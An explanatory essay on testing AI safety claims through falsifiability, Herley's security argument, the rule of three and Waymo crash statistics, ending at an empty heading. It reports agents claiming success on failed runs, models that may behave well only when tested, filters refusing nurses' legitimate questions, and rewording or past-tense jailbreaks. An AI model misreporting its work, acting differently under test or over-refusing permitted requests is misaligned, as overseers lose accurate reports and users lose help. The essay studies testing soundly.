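# Can claims that an AI system is safe be tested? Verification, refutation and trust

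## What it means to test a claim that an AI system is safe

A safety claim about an AI system is a statement that the system, in a given use, will not cause a given kind of harm more often than a stated rate. Developers make such claims when they release a model, regulators ask for evidence of them, and hospitals, banks and private users act on them. Many claims are less complete and do little more than call the system "safe". Fearnley and Habli argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the word now covers milder and quite different harms in AI than it did in safety science, the engineering discipline that studies accidents.

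Suppose a company builds an agent, an AI model that carries out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions. This agent pays invoices for small businesses. The company tests it on 10,000 test inboxes, many of them containing forged bills, and the agent pays none of the forgeries. The company then announces that its agent is safe.

### Four claims behind "it passed the tests"

The announcement could mean any of these:

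- nobody saw the agent fail;
- the agent passed this suite of tests;
- the agent will not fail in use;
- the agent cannot fail.

The claim that nobody saw an AI system fail describes what observers noticed, so before accepting it, a customer has to know who looked, what they examined, and whether they would have noticed a failure. A record of no failures may be worthless if the company compiled it by reading the agent's own summaries of its work. *An agent's account of its own work is not evidence of what...*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes 160 runs in which agents worked on a web page and then reported how the task had gone. Many runs failed, and in every failed run the agent reported success. A separate check of the page found the failures, using a success condition that the experimenter had set beforehand and hidden from the agents.

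The claim that an agent passed the suite is firmer, since anybody with the same 10,000 inboxes, version of the agent and scoring rule can rerun the tests, but it is still modest because it covers only those three things. The scoring rule has to be set before the result is known. The essay *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* compares this to testing a metal bar, which an engineer can pass or fail because the larger system it belongs to dictates, for instance, the temperatures it must withstand. Audits of AI models, the essay says, check for many known kinds of failure without any such standard. The agent also has to be retested after each update because, as the Alan Turing Institute's *AI Agent Safety Testing* points out, its safe behaviour may become unsafe when the underlying model or its tools change.

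Customers mostly want to know whether the agent will fail in use, on inboxes that nobody at the company wrote. Answering them means making a prediction, which needs evidence that the tests resemble the work, preferably including a record from real use. It also needs a failure rate, because almost every machine fails sometimes. Nuclear regulation uses claims of this form. *Affirmative safety* (2024) reports that a reactor design must show that the expected frequency of core damage is below once in 10,000 years. For AI, the weakest part of such a claim is the resemblance between test and use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with more than 100 contributing experts, describes an experiment on language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such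 as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable models.

"It cannot fail" is a claim about every possible inbox, including those that will never occur, and tests can cover only some of them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which says developers of the most dangerous systems should have to show that their systems are safe, argues that experiments alone are not enough to guarantee safety. Supporting the claim would require an argument from how the agent works, ideally a proof that no input can make it pay a forged bill.

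### Popper's asymmetry

Passing a test does not prove that a system cannot fail. This gap is an old problem in the philosophy of science, and Karl Popper (1902–1994) built his account of science around it. "All swans are white" is a universal statement, about every swan, seen or unseen. No number of white swans proves it, since the next may be black, but a single black swan refutes it. The reverse is true of a bare existence statement, which says only that something exists somewhere. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* uses the example "unicorns exist", which one unicorn would prove but a fruitless search in one place would not refute, because there could be a unicorn somewhere else.

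The forum thread *Karl Popper summoning demons* reproduces Popper's example of a theory that some sequence of Latin couplets will make the Devil appear if someone pronounces it in the right manner at the right time and place. A successful recital would verify this theory, but a failed one would not refute it, because the couplets, the manner, the time or the place might have been wrong. The claim "Some prompt will make this model explain how to build a bomb" can likewise be verified by one successful prompt but not refuted by a failed one.

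Popper concluded that a scientific theory must forbid something and could therefore turn out false. He called a theory corroborated if it had survived serious attempts to refute it. People may keep using such a theory for the time being, but they haven't shown it to be true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, corroboration counts only where the prediction was risky. If all the forged bills in the 10,000 inboxes were crude, the agent's record corroborates very little. Forgeries by people who badly wanted the agent to fail would be a stronger test, even if there were far fewer of them.

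Refutation is less certain in practice than in logic, because an apparent counterexample may itself be a mistake. Popper compared accepting an observation to a jury's verdict, which people reach by agreed rules and may later have to overturn. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) used a similar process in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*. They took 97 harmful requests from a benchmark, used a program to reword them into 1,836 variants, and gave the originals and the variants to two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Three automated classifiers, deciding by majority, flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but complied with a variant. Three researchers then read every flagged case to check whether the variant still requested the same harm and whether the model had really complied. They confirmed only 19 cases, so the raw count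 would have overstated the failures by a factor of sixteen.

### Verifiable, falsifiable, testable in practice

A claim is verifiable if some possible observation would establish that it is true. For example, someone watching the tests could verify the claim "The agent paid no forged bill in these 10,000 tests." No observation could verify "The agent will never pay a forged bill," because however long the agent's record is, it could still pay the next forged bill it receives.

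A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. "The agent will never pay a forged bill" is falsifiable because a single such payment would disprove it, though the claim may still be true. "Some email would trick the agent into paying" is not falsifiable. Neither is a statement that Moshood and colleagues quote from the developers' documentation, that models will occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts. Compliance is consistent with this statement, and so is a long run of refusals, because "occasionally" specifies no frequency.

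Verifiability and falsifiability are logical properties, and a claim can have both and still not help anyone who has to decide this year. "This system, running a national power grid, will cause at most one blackout in the next fifty years" is verifiable and falsifiable, but checking it could take fifty years. A claim is testable in practice if somebody can safely make the observation that would count for or against it, with the time and money available. The power-grid claim doesn't meet this standard, but "This model refuses at least 95% of these 97 requests" easily does. Both models in the study by Moshood and colleagues refused more than 95%.

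There are too many possible messages for a tester to verify safety by trying them all. This would work in principle, despite Popper's argument that universal claims cannot be verified, if messages had limited length and the agent always treated the same message in the same way. The number of messages would then be finite, and a tester could check that none makes the agent act unsafely. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ strings of exactly 100 words, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. Most are gibberish, but the tester can't skip them because nobody knows in advance that gibberish is harmless.

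Whether a claim can be tested also depends on who is testing it. Moshood and colleagues identified 56 safety claims about self-harm, violence and bias in the two models' system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's tests and their results. An outsider who can only send prompts could gather evidence on 29 of them. Most of the other 27 concern the inside of the system or test procedures that outsiders cannot repeat. The researchers' benchmark contained at least one relevant request for 17 of the 29. A lapse from refusal to compliance would contradict nine of those 17 claims, and the 19 confirmed lapses contradicted six of the nine. Where the researchers found no lapse, they recorded "no counterexample observed" rather than "verified".

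Even a confirmed lapse may not refute a claim, because the claim's scope can be disputed. In a passage on a bias benchmark, the card for Claude Opus 4.8 described a habit of the model and added that it "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". The model refused to list slurs against one ethnic group but, when the wording changed slightly, listed slurs against another in five runs out of five. Moshood and colleagues counted this as a counterexample. Anthropic, the developer, could fairly reply that the sentence described only results on that benchmark.

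### The tests in use

A benchmark gives every model the same set of tasks and scores the answers, so models can be compared. The scores are a poor guide to how a model will respond to slightly different inputs. For example, Bengio and colleagues cite work in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training.

In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people search for failures and adapt their attacks to the model they are testing. Some programs automate this by using one language model to revise a prompt repeatedly until it works on another model. Red-teaming reveals the worst behaviour that these attackers managed to produce, and the result varies with who is on the team, how many rounds they get and which tools the model has. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risk does not mean the risk is low, since testers with limited access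 or resources often miss bugs.

Benchmarks and red-teaming are usually behavioural tests, which give a system inputs and judge only what it outputs or does. Field tests apply the same idea to real work. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in one medical setting, where models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses.

Audits can cover the company as well as the model. An auditor may review performance, or may examine records and procedures to check whether the developer follows outside standards and its own policies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that third parties rigorously audit the safety and security practices of leading AI companies.

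A system card is the developer's account of tests, and readers see only what the developer chose to include. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the chemical and biological misuse sections of three of the more detailed reports from spring 2025 with a reporting standard, to see which parts of the method were missing. An outsider who doesn't know the method cannot tell how hard a test was.

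Outside evaluators provide a second check. OpenAI describes three arrangements: independent tests of risky capabilities, reviews of its own methods, and sessions in which subject experts probe a model directly. However, these evaluators work "on behalf of the companies that create" the systems, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The arrangement depends on the companies' voluntary cooperation, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), so evaluators can observe only what the companies let them see.

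### Why reading the code does not settle it

A reviewer can also check ordinary software by reading its code. If a programmer had written the invoice agent by hand, the code would contain a line like "if the supplier is not on the approved list, do not pay". The reviewer could find that line and work out whether anything bypasses it.

Nobody writes such a line for a neural network, the kind of program behind today's general-purpose models. The code that people write sets out arithmetic. A network consists of layers of nodes, and in the basic design each node takes numbers x₁ to xₙ from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and passes on

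y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where f is a simple fixed function. The same code could run an agent that pays forged bills and an agent that does not. The difference lies in the weights, and no person chooses those. During training the model produces an output, an algorithm measures the error and shifts the weights slightly so as to reduce it, and the process repeats over an immense number of examples. A general-purpose model ends up with billions or trillions of these adjustable numbers.

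A developer can print out every number in a neural network but cannot turn those numbers into a rule for how it behaves. Bengio and colleagues explain that a network represents information in a highly distributed way, so researchers struggle to isolate the parts responsible for a given behaviour and often cannot trace how an input leads to an output. Methods for interpreting networks rely on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead. To find out whether an agent will pay a forged bill, a reviewer usually still has to send it one and see what it does.

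Five problems make it hard to draw the conclusions customers care about from test results. No number of successes can verify a universal claim of safety, though a single failure can refute it. Some failures are so rare that a tester would need to run more trials than anyone could to expect even one. A model that can distinguish a test from real use may behave well only in the test, so a safe system and an unsafe one can produce the same results. For the gravest harms, the decisive evidence would be the catastrophe itself. And some developers word their claims so loosely that no result could count against them.

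## Why a failure can refute safety but no clean record can refute danger

Computer security had this problem before AI did. Many people in the field accept that a break-in shows a system is insecure, but a year without one does not show it is secure. The Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley further argued in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that if nobody can observe that a system is secure, nobody can observe that a safeguard is unnecessary.

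### Necessary and sufficient safeguards

Herley's main example is the password on a bank account. Let Y be the set of passwords that will keep the account from harm indefinitely. If a thief guesses the password, the owner learns that it was outside Y. But if nobody guesses it this year, somebody still might next year, so the owner can never observe that it is inside Y. Herley calls such a set untestable.

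Now take a safeguard, such as making passwords random and more than 40 characters long, and let X be the set of passwords that have it. Someone might claim that X is sufficient for security, meaning that every password in X is also in Y. A thief who guesses one long random password refutes this. Someone else might claim that X is necessary, meaning that every password in Y is also in X, so anything shorter is insecure. To refute that, a critic has to produce a short password that is in Y. The critic can produce any number of short passwords but cannot show that any of them is in Y, so no possible observation refutes the claim of necessity.

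Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That record doesn't refute the claim that such a password is unsafe, because a thief could still guess it later.

The same argument applies to AI. Suppose a developer adds an output filter, a second program that checks a model's answers and blocks harmful ones. "The filter makes the model safe" is a claim of sufficiency, and one harm caused by an answer the filter missed refutes it. "A model without the filter is unsafe" is a claim of necessity. A critic could point to an unfiltered model that has harmed nobody in three years, but the developer could reply that it might still harm somebody later.

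The claim that filters are sufficient for safety is easily confused with the claim that they are necessary, because each unfiltered model that does harm fits both. Anyone who replaces "sufficient" with "necessary" therefore makes a stronger claim that can no longer be refuted. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends that claims about security evolve through counterexamples, as Popper thought scientific theories should. This can work for claims of sufficiency but not for claims of necessity, because no counterexample to them is ever observed.

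### What a deadline changes

The claim that an AI system will never do harm is as falsifiable as "All swans are white", since one harm would refute it. People sometimes call safety claims unfalsifiable, but that description fits the opposite claim, "This system will do harm some day", which one harm would verify and no clean record can refute. Undated predictions of an AI catastrophe have this form. Only a harm can settle a dispute between the two claims, and it would always do so in favor of the side that predicted danger.

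Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, put the asymmetry into logical notation. A program P is safe if

∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s),

which means that for every input x and every number of steps s, running P on x for s steps produces no violation of the safety rule. P is unsafe if ∃x ∃s Viol(P, x, s), meaning that some input produces a violation after some number of steps. One bad run settles the second statement, while any number of good runs can leave the first one open.

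Kang and Kim prove that, for programs in general, even a very capable AI attacker's failure to break a program does not show that the program is safe. If a method tries attacks on each program and gives up after a number of attempts that it can compute in advance, it will pass infinitely many unsafe programs, however cleverly an AI chooses which attacks to try first. The failed attacks alone don't show whether a later one would have worked.

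If a tester fixes the input and the number of steps, running the program settles the matter. A deadline does something similar for claims about real use. Here are four claims about the agent that pays invoices, assuming that somebody would notice if it paid a forgery:

| Claim | Can an observation verify it? | Can an observation refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent will never pay a forged bill | No | Yes, one payment |
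| The agent will pay a forged bill some day | Yes, one payment | No |
| The agent will pay no forged bill this year | Yes, at the end of the year | Yes, one payment |
| The agent will pay a forged bill this year | Yes, one payment | Yes, at the end of the year |

When their claims have a date attached, the optimist and the pessimist run the same risk of being wrong. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that advanced AI systems are safe, already includes a time limit of this kind. It describes how a developer might argue that a system is incapable of causing unacceptable harm. One premise is that the system will still fail at certain dangerous tasks during the "deployment window", even as it learns or people modify it. The premise can be refuted throughout that window, and afterwards the developer has to make a new argument.

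A claim that a safeguard is necessary also becomes testable if it has a deadline. "Every agent without a filter pays a forged bill within a year" is false if one unfiltered agent goes a year without paying one. Herley's fifteen years without incident would refute the claim that a thief guesses every six-letter password within ten. Few people who call a safeguard necessary would claim that much. They usually mean that going without it is too risky. That is a claim about how often harm happens, so one unharmed case does not refute it.

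### The ratchet

Herley's practical worry is that useless measures pile up on a list of safeguards over the years. Each new attack, even an imagined one, is a reason to add a safeguard, but no observation can show that a safeguard already on the list is unnecessary. The list therefore only grows, and any safeguard added by mistake stays on it.

Nobody can sort the list by importance either. A manager could put the most effective measures first if their effects had been measured, but when the measures rest on untested assumptions, the manager has to guess which assumption is more plausible. Herley cites a survey of 231 security experts who differed widely on which advice to users mattered most. It may even be impossible to follow all the advice at once. Using a different password for every account is sufficient to stop a breach at one from spreading to the others. Someone who treats this as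 necessary, and has 100 accounts with passwords of moderate strength, must memorise 4,525 random bits, which is like learning π to 1,362 places.

AI safeguards that refuse legitimate requests can fall into the same pattern. Suppose nurses and the general public use the same assistant, and someone gets its help in poisoning a relative. The developer adds a filter that refuses every question about dangerous doses of medicines, including those from nurses who need to know when a dose becomes toxic. If a year passes without another poisoning, the developer may conclude that the filter works, though such cases are rare and there would probably have been none that year anyway. A second poisoning would have been a reason to make the filter stricter, so neither outcome gives the developer a reason to drop it.

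Test suites may have the same bias. Moshood and colleagues built theirs from harmful requests to look for lapses. Each lapse they confirmed is an argument for another safeguard. But such a suite cannot show that an existing safeguard blocks questions from nurses, because it contains no such questions.

The comparison with passwords fails in one respect. A developer can estimate how many legitimate requests the filter blocks by having people review a sample of refusals. If enough nurses complain or leave, the developer may well weaken the filter, so the list can get shorter. But commercial pressure would lead the developer to remove a useful filter as readily as a useless one, without anyone learning which this one was.

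### Three ways out that Herley rejects

A company could define security as meeting a list of goals. For the invoice agent, these might be to check every supplier against an approved list and to phone the supplier about any change of bank details. An inspector can observe whether an agent meets these goals, but the customers wanted an agent that doesn't pay forged bills. If a forger gets onto the approved list, the agent can meet every goal and still pay a forged bill, which refutes the claim that the goals are sufficient. The company would then add another goal, conceding that the goals were never the real aim. Nobody can refute the claim that the goals are necessary, because that would require showing that an agent that misses one is still secure, and no clean record can show that.

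Another proposal is to call a system insecure if harm *can* happen, whether or not it ever does. Security then means that harm is impossible, which nobody can observe. A formal proof would have to start from assumptions about attackers. An attacker can refute the assumption that attackers cannot do something, such as solve a certain mathematical problem, by doing it, but nothing can refute the assumption that they can do something, such as obtain the file of stored passwords. Herley points out that arguments that a safeguard is necessary depend on assumptions of this second kind. Without any assumption, "harm can happen without the filter" is close to a tautology, because anything can happen if nothing prevents it.

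This objection is weaker for AI than for password security, because a tester can often show that a model can give a harmful answer by getting it to give one. That verifies a claim about what the model can do, but it doesn't show whether anyone outside the test will ask for the answer and act on it.

The most natural weaker claim is that a safeguard improves security. This claim is established if people who use the safeguard suffer less harm than people who don't, and its opposite is established if they suffer more. If the two groups suffer about the same harm, a defender can reply that the safeguard is a second line of defence, which helps only when the first fails, as lifeboats help only when a ship sinks. The defender can also reply that attackers may have found an easier route for now, or that the attack may be so rare, hitting one user in a million each year, that a study would need millions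 of users and several years to detect a difference. Each of these replies may be correct, but if a defender always has one available, a finding of no difference never counts against the safeguard.

As a partial remedy, Herley suggests stating in advance the conditions under which the safeguard should make a visible difference. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is not a usable condition, because nobody can show that an attacker was motivated enough. In the 2017 interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness*, he advises managers to describe the evidence that would convince them they were wrong about a policy. If they can't, he thinks something is wrong with the policy.

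### Measuring whether a safeguard helps

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2016), in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, called Herley's conclusion "both true and not true". Schneier agreed that it is easier to demand that air passengers take off their shoes than to argue that they needn't. But he wrote that people can still estimate and compare the cost-effectiveness of different measures, even if this is often more of an art than a science. Herley replied in the comments that he agreed and wished people did it more. He complained that somebody can dismiss a measurement that shows no benefit by saying that the safeguard is necessary against a sufficiently motivated attacker.

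Comparison with a control group can show how well a safety measure works. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation over eight months. The organisation randomly assigned employees to one of four types of training or to none, then sent them ten kinds of email simulating phishing, which tricks people into clicking harmful links. Trained employees who clicked saw a lesson on phishing, while those in the control group saw only an error page. Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. The choice of email mattered far more, with some emails fooling 1–2% of recipients and others more than 30%.

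This trial also avoided the lifeboat reply, because the organisation staged the attacks itself instead of waiting for criminals. It did not refute the claim that phishing training is necessary for security, and no trial could. But a hospital can decide what to pay for without refuting that claim. It needs to know how much the training reduces clicks, which the trial measured.

The history of password rules shows both the ratchet and a way to reverse it. *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (Herley and van Oorschot, 2017) recounts that researchers recommended in 1978 that passwords include capitals, digits and special characters. They assumed that users would then choose something close to a random string. Hardly anybody checked this assumption for three decades, while organisations worked hard to make users comply. Later studies found that it was wrong.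 Another experiment found that when people had to change their passwords, the new ones were often easy to guess from the old. The US standards agency's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (NIST, 2025) now forbid the services they cover from requiring mixtures of character types or periodic changes, though these services must still force a change if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password.

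So safeguards can be removed from the list. The researchers tested an assumption in the argument for each rule, about how people behave when they have to follow it, and found that it was wrong. They did this without finding a simple password that they knew to be secure. Many arguments for safeguards contain a similar step that could be tested. In this case the checking took over thirty years, which supports Herley's view that untested justifications let errors last.

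Herley and van Oorschot blame such episodes on a wider neglect of scientific method in security research. They also reject the excuse that security is a special case because attackers adapt, pointing out that biologists study pathogens that evolve. Spring, Moore and Pym (2017), in *Practicing a Science of Security*, reply that philosophers of science no longer treat falsification as the central test, and that asking whether a claim is falsifiable gives researchers little help in designing reliable observations. They would accept case studies and natural experiments alongside trials. One of their examples is a password-strength meter that led people to choose better passwords in the laboratory but made no discernible difference in a field experiment with low-value accounts. This reply does not affect Herley's proof, which is a matter of logic, but it suggests that the proof matters less for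 everyday decisions than it first appears to, since those decisions seldom depend on whether a measure is strictly necessary.

Developers don't always claim necessity. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the claims made in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some are comparative, such as the claim that a system is at least as safe as the previous version on relevant misuse benchmarks. A worse score would refute that claim. But if both versions have the same filter, the comparison doesn't show what effect the filter has. A reader of Schneier's post raised this problem about autopilots, arguing that every plane has one, so there are no planes without them to compare.

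AI developers are better placed, because they can switch off a filter in a copy of the model and test the copy. Suppose the developer of the medical assistant sends both versions 1,000 requests that imitate poisoners and 1,000 real questions from nurses. Both versions refuse the same 990 harmful requests, but the filtered one also refuses 80 of the nurses' questions. That refutes the claim that the filter stops requests like these that the model alone would answer. A defender can still insist that some other request would get through without the filter, but no test can refute that until somebody says what sort of request they mean.

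## How much testing a rare failure requires

Once someone specifies the type of request, a tester can start counting failures. The invoice agent paid no forged bills in 10,000 test inboxes. If its maker claims that it will pay a forged bill in fewer than one in a million inboxes, 10,000 clean tests are far too few to support that claim.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that an inbox gets the agent to pay a forged bill. The agent passes one test with probability 1 − p and, if the tests are independent, passes n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes such a run unlikely. By a common convention, testers exclude any value of p that would produce a run this clean less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot exclude solves

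(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if a system passes n tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For the invoice agent, the limit is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a product with a billion uses a day would fail 300,000 times a day. The agent's true failure rate may be far lower, but the tests cannot show that. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million tests without a failure, and the same product could still fail 1,000 times a day.

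A clean run excludes a failure rate only if that rate would have produced about three failures on average. If the agent does fail, the limit rises to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two. The limit also depends on the confidence level: with no failures, it is 4.6/n at 99% and only 0.7/n at 50%. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, notes that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components.

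"95% confidence" describes how often the method misleads, not the chance that the failure rate is below the limit. If twenty companies each test an agent that fails in 3 inboxes out of 10,000, about one of them will get a clean run of 10,000 by luck and can then advertise the best result. The same thing happens if one company runs twenty test suites and publishes only the cleanest.

A single payment refutes the claim that the agent never pays a forged bill, but not the claim that it pays one in at most one inbox in 10,000. Suppose the agent fails twice in the first 100 inboxes. The company can blame bad luck, and it could be right, because no number of failures strictly contradicts a claim about probability. But an agent that met the claim would do this badly in only about one in 20,000 such tests, so a sensible customer will reject the claim anyway. The customer is then following a rule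 of treating results this improbable as a refutation and accepting that this will sometimes be wrong. The customer should choose the rule before the test, because otherwise the company can ask for stronger evidence whenever it dislikes the result.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The rule of three holds only if the tests are independent, resemble real use and reveal every failure, and if nobody changes the system afterwards. AI products can break all of these conditions.

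Suppose the company made its 10,000 inboxes from 50 kinds of forgery, changing the names and amounts 200 times for each. If the agent treats all the variants of a forgery alike, the company has in effect run only 50 tests, and the upper limit is 3/50, or 6%. Failures in use can also come in clusters, because every copy of the agent has the same weights. A forger who finds an email that works on one customer's agent can send it to all the others. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) describes a similar cluster of failures in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights and many of Waymo's driverless taxis froze at once, blocking major intersections. A calculation that assumed the cars stalled independently would have made so many simultaneous stalls look practically impossible.

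A system's failure rate depends on where it is used. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the same operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others, and that engineers had no method for converting a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. The invoice agent's failure rate is even harder to predict from tests because forgers choose its inputs. They drop the emails that fail to fool the agent and send more of the ones that succeed, so the agent faces a higher share of emails that fool it in real use than it did in the tests.

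If the tester notices only half of the failures, the upper limit doubles to 6/n. In general it is 3/(dn), where d is the share of failures that somebody notices. People notice most car crashes, but a patient who gets slightly wrong medical advice from a chatbot may never find out. Unnoticed failures matter most after release. A product with a billion uses a day reaches three million uses in under five minutes, so its developer soon has data from far more uses than any test suite could provide, but that data includes only the failures somebody notices.

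Littlewood and Strigini write that most calculations of how software improves assume every repair works, yet a repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could be. To regain confidence, the developer has to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. A developer that changes its model every few weeks may therefore never run any one version for long enough.

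### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers had to deal with these numbers long before AI developers did. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini explain why this is not absurd: at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many systems that could fail this way.

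In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to check such a requirement by testing. They took a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a 10-hour mission, which has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running side by side, testers would still wait 114 years on average to see one failure. By the rule of three, all 10,000 copies would have to run without a failure for about 342 years to show with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement.

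Flight software is especially hard to test because it takes in new data ten or more times a second and a test runs no faster than a flight. Butler and Finelli also considered systems that make decisions rarely and that testers can run quickly. At ten test inputs a second, a system that normally receives one input a day would need 1.32 years of testing, and one that receives an input a month would need 16 days. The invoice agent is closer to these systems than to an autopilot, since it may see only a few forgeries a month and its maker can run thousands of copies at once. The number of runs is therefore a smaller obstacle for many AI products than it was for aircraft. But somebody also has to check whether each answer was right, and Butler and Finelli warn that this often takes much longer than producing the answer.

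Repairing each fault that testing reveals brings a system closer to the target, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose developers fixed it after every failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing reveals the faults that cause frequent failures early, and those that remain cause failures only rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

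Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a clean run is worth to somebody who starts with no opinion about a system. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Being 95% sure of a year without failure requires nineteen such years first. This calculation gives the probability of future operation without failure instead of a limit on the failure rate, but it leads to much the same conclusion, that a record without failures supports predictions only for a period of about the same length or shorter.

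In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg called a question trans-scientific if it is about facts and can be stated in the language of science, but science cannot answer it. One of his examples was the effect of 150 millirems of X-rays on mice, a dose close to what the authorities then considered acceptable for the public in a year. If the effect of X-rays is proportional to the dose, this amount should raise the mutation rate by half a percent. Checking that directly would take about eight billion mice at 95% confidence, and 195 million at 60%.

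Weinberg's other example was the chance of a catastrophic accident at a nuclear reactor, which engineers put at about one in ten million per year. They calculated this rate by listing the ways an accident could start and multiplying the failure rates of the parts. Weinberg objected that nobody could prove the list was complete. To measure the rate directly, they would have had to run, say, 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years.

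Both claims are falsifiable, and only the cost of testing makes them untestable in practice. Such questions can become scientific if the tests get cheap enough, as has partly happened for driverless cars.

### Driverless cars

In 2013, Americans drove nearly three trillion miles and 32,719 people died in crashes, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe. This follows from the rule of three, which here means dividing 3 by the death rate per mile. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time of the study, Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles.

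The 275 million miles are a minimum, because they assume that no one dies. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require recording about 96 deaths. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, and safer cars would need longer. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would show that driverless cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by driving them before release.

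Waymo put its cars into service and accumulated miles while carrying paying passengers. When the company was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* estimated that it might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average US driver. The service then grew much faster. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, more than half of them in the last nine months of that period.

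That is almost exactly RAND's 275 million, but the match proves nothing, because RAND's figure assumes no deaths. By January 2026, people had died in two crashes that involved Waymo cars. In San Francisco, a Tesla going 98 miles an hour ran into a line of cars waiting at a red light and killed somebody in one of them. That car then bumped an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and a different car then hit and killed the motorcyclist. It isn't clear that the Waymo contributed to the death in either case.

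Waymo's data page compares crashes involving its cars with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The approximate counts in the first three rows below are calculated from the percentages and differences on that page. The last row uses a national average of one vehicle involved in a fatal crash per 56 million vehicle miles, from The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*.

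| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Serious injury or death, Atlanta only | 1.9 | 0 |
| Any death, over the 127 million miles to September 2025 | 2.3 | 2 |

The 82% reduction in injury crashes is based on too many crashes for chance to explain it. For serious injuries and deaths together, the reduction is 95%. There were only three such crashes, but even the upper limit after three events, about 7.8, is less than a seventh of the number expected of human drivers. The 100% reduction that Waymo's page shows for Atlanta is much weaker evidence, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a clean record there about 15% of the time.

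Nobody can yet tell whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo accepts this and does not report deaths separately. Even if its cars had been in only two fatal crashes by June 2026, a fleet as deadly as the national average would have had about a one in seven chance of being in two or fewer. Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, has estimated that a clear comparison would need around two billion miles of driving.

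With so few deaths, the result depends on how they are counted. Zipper reports a calculation that divides 127 million miles by two deaths to get one death per 64 million miles, which looks worse than the human average of one per 80 million. But most fatal crashes involve several vehicles, and this method counts the whole death against Waymo, while the human average spreads it over every vehicle's miles. The Argument counts involvements in fatal crashes for both Waymo and human drivers, which puts Waymo slightly ahead, at one per 64 million miles against one per 56 million. Koopman prefers to divide each death among the vehicles in the crash, which makes Waymo's share of the two deaths 0.47, or one death per 270 million miles. The Argument, which favours Waymo, agrees that none of these figures can settle the question.

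#### An outside check

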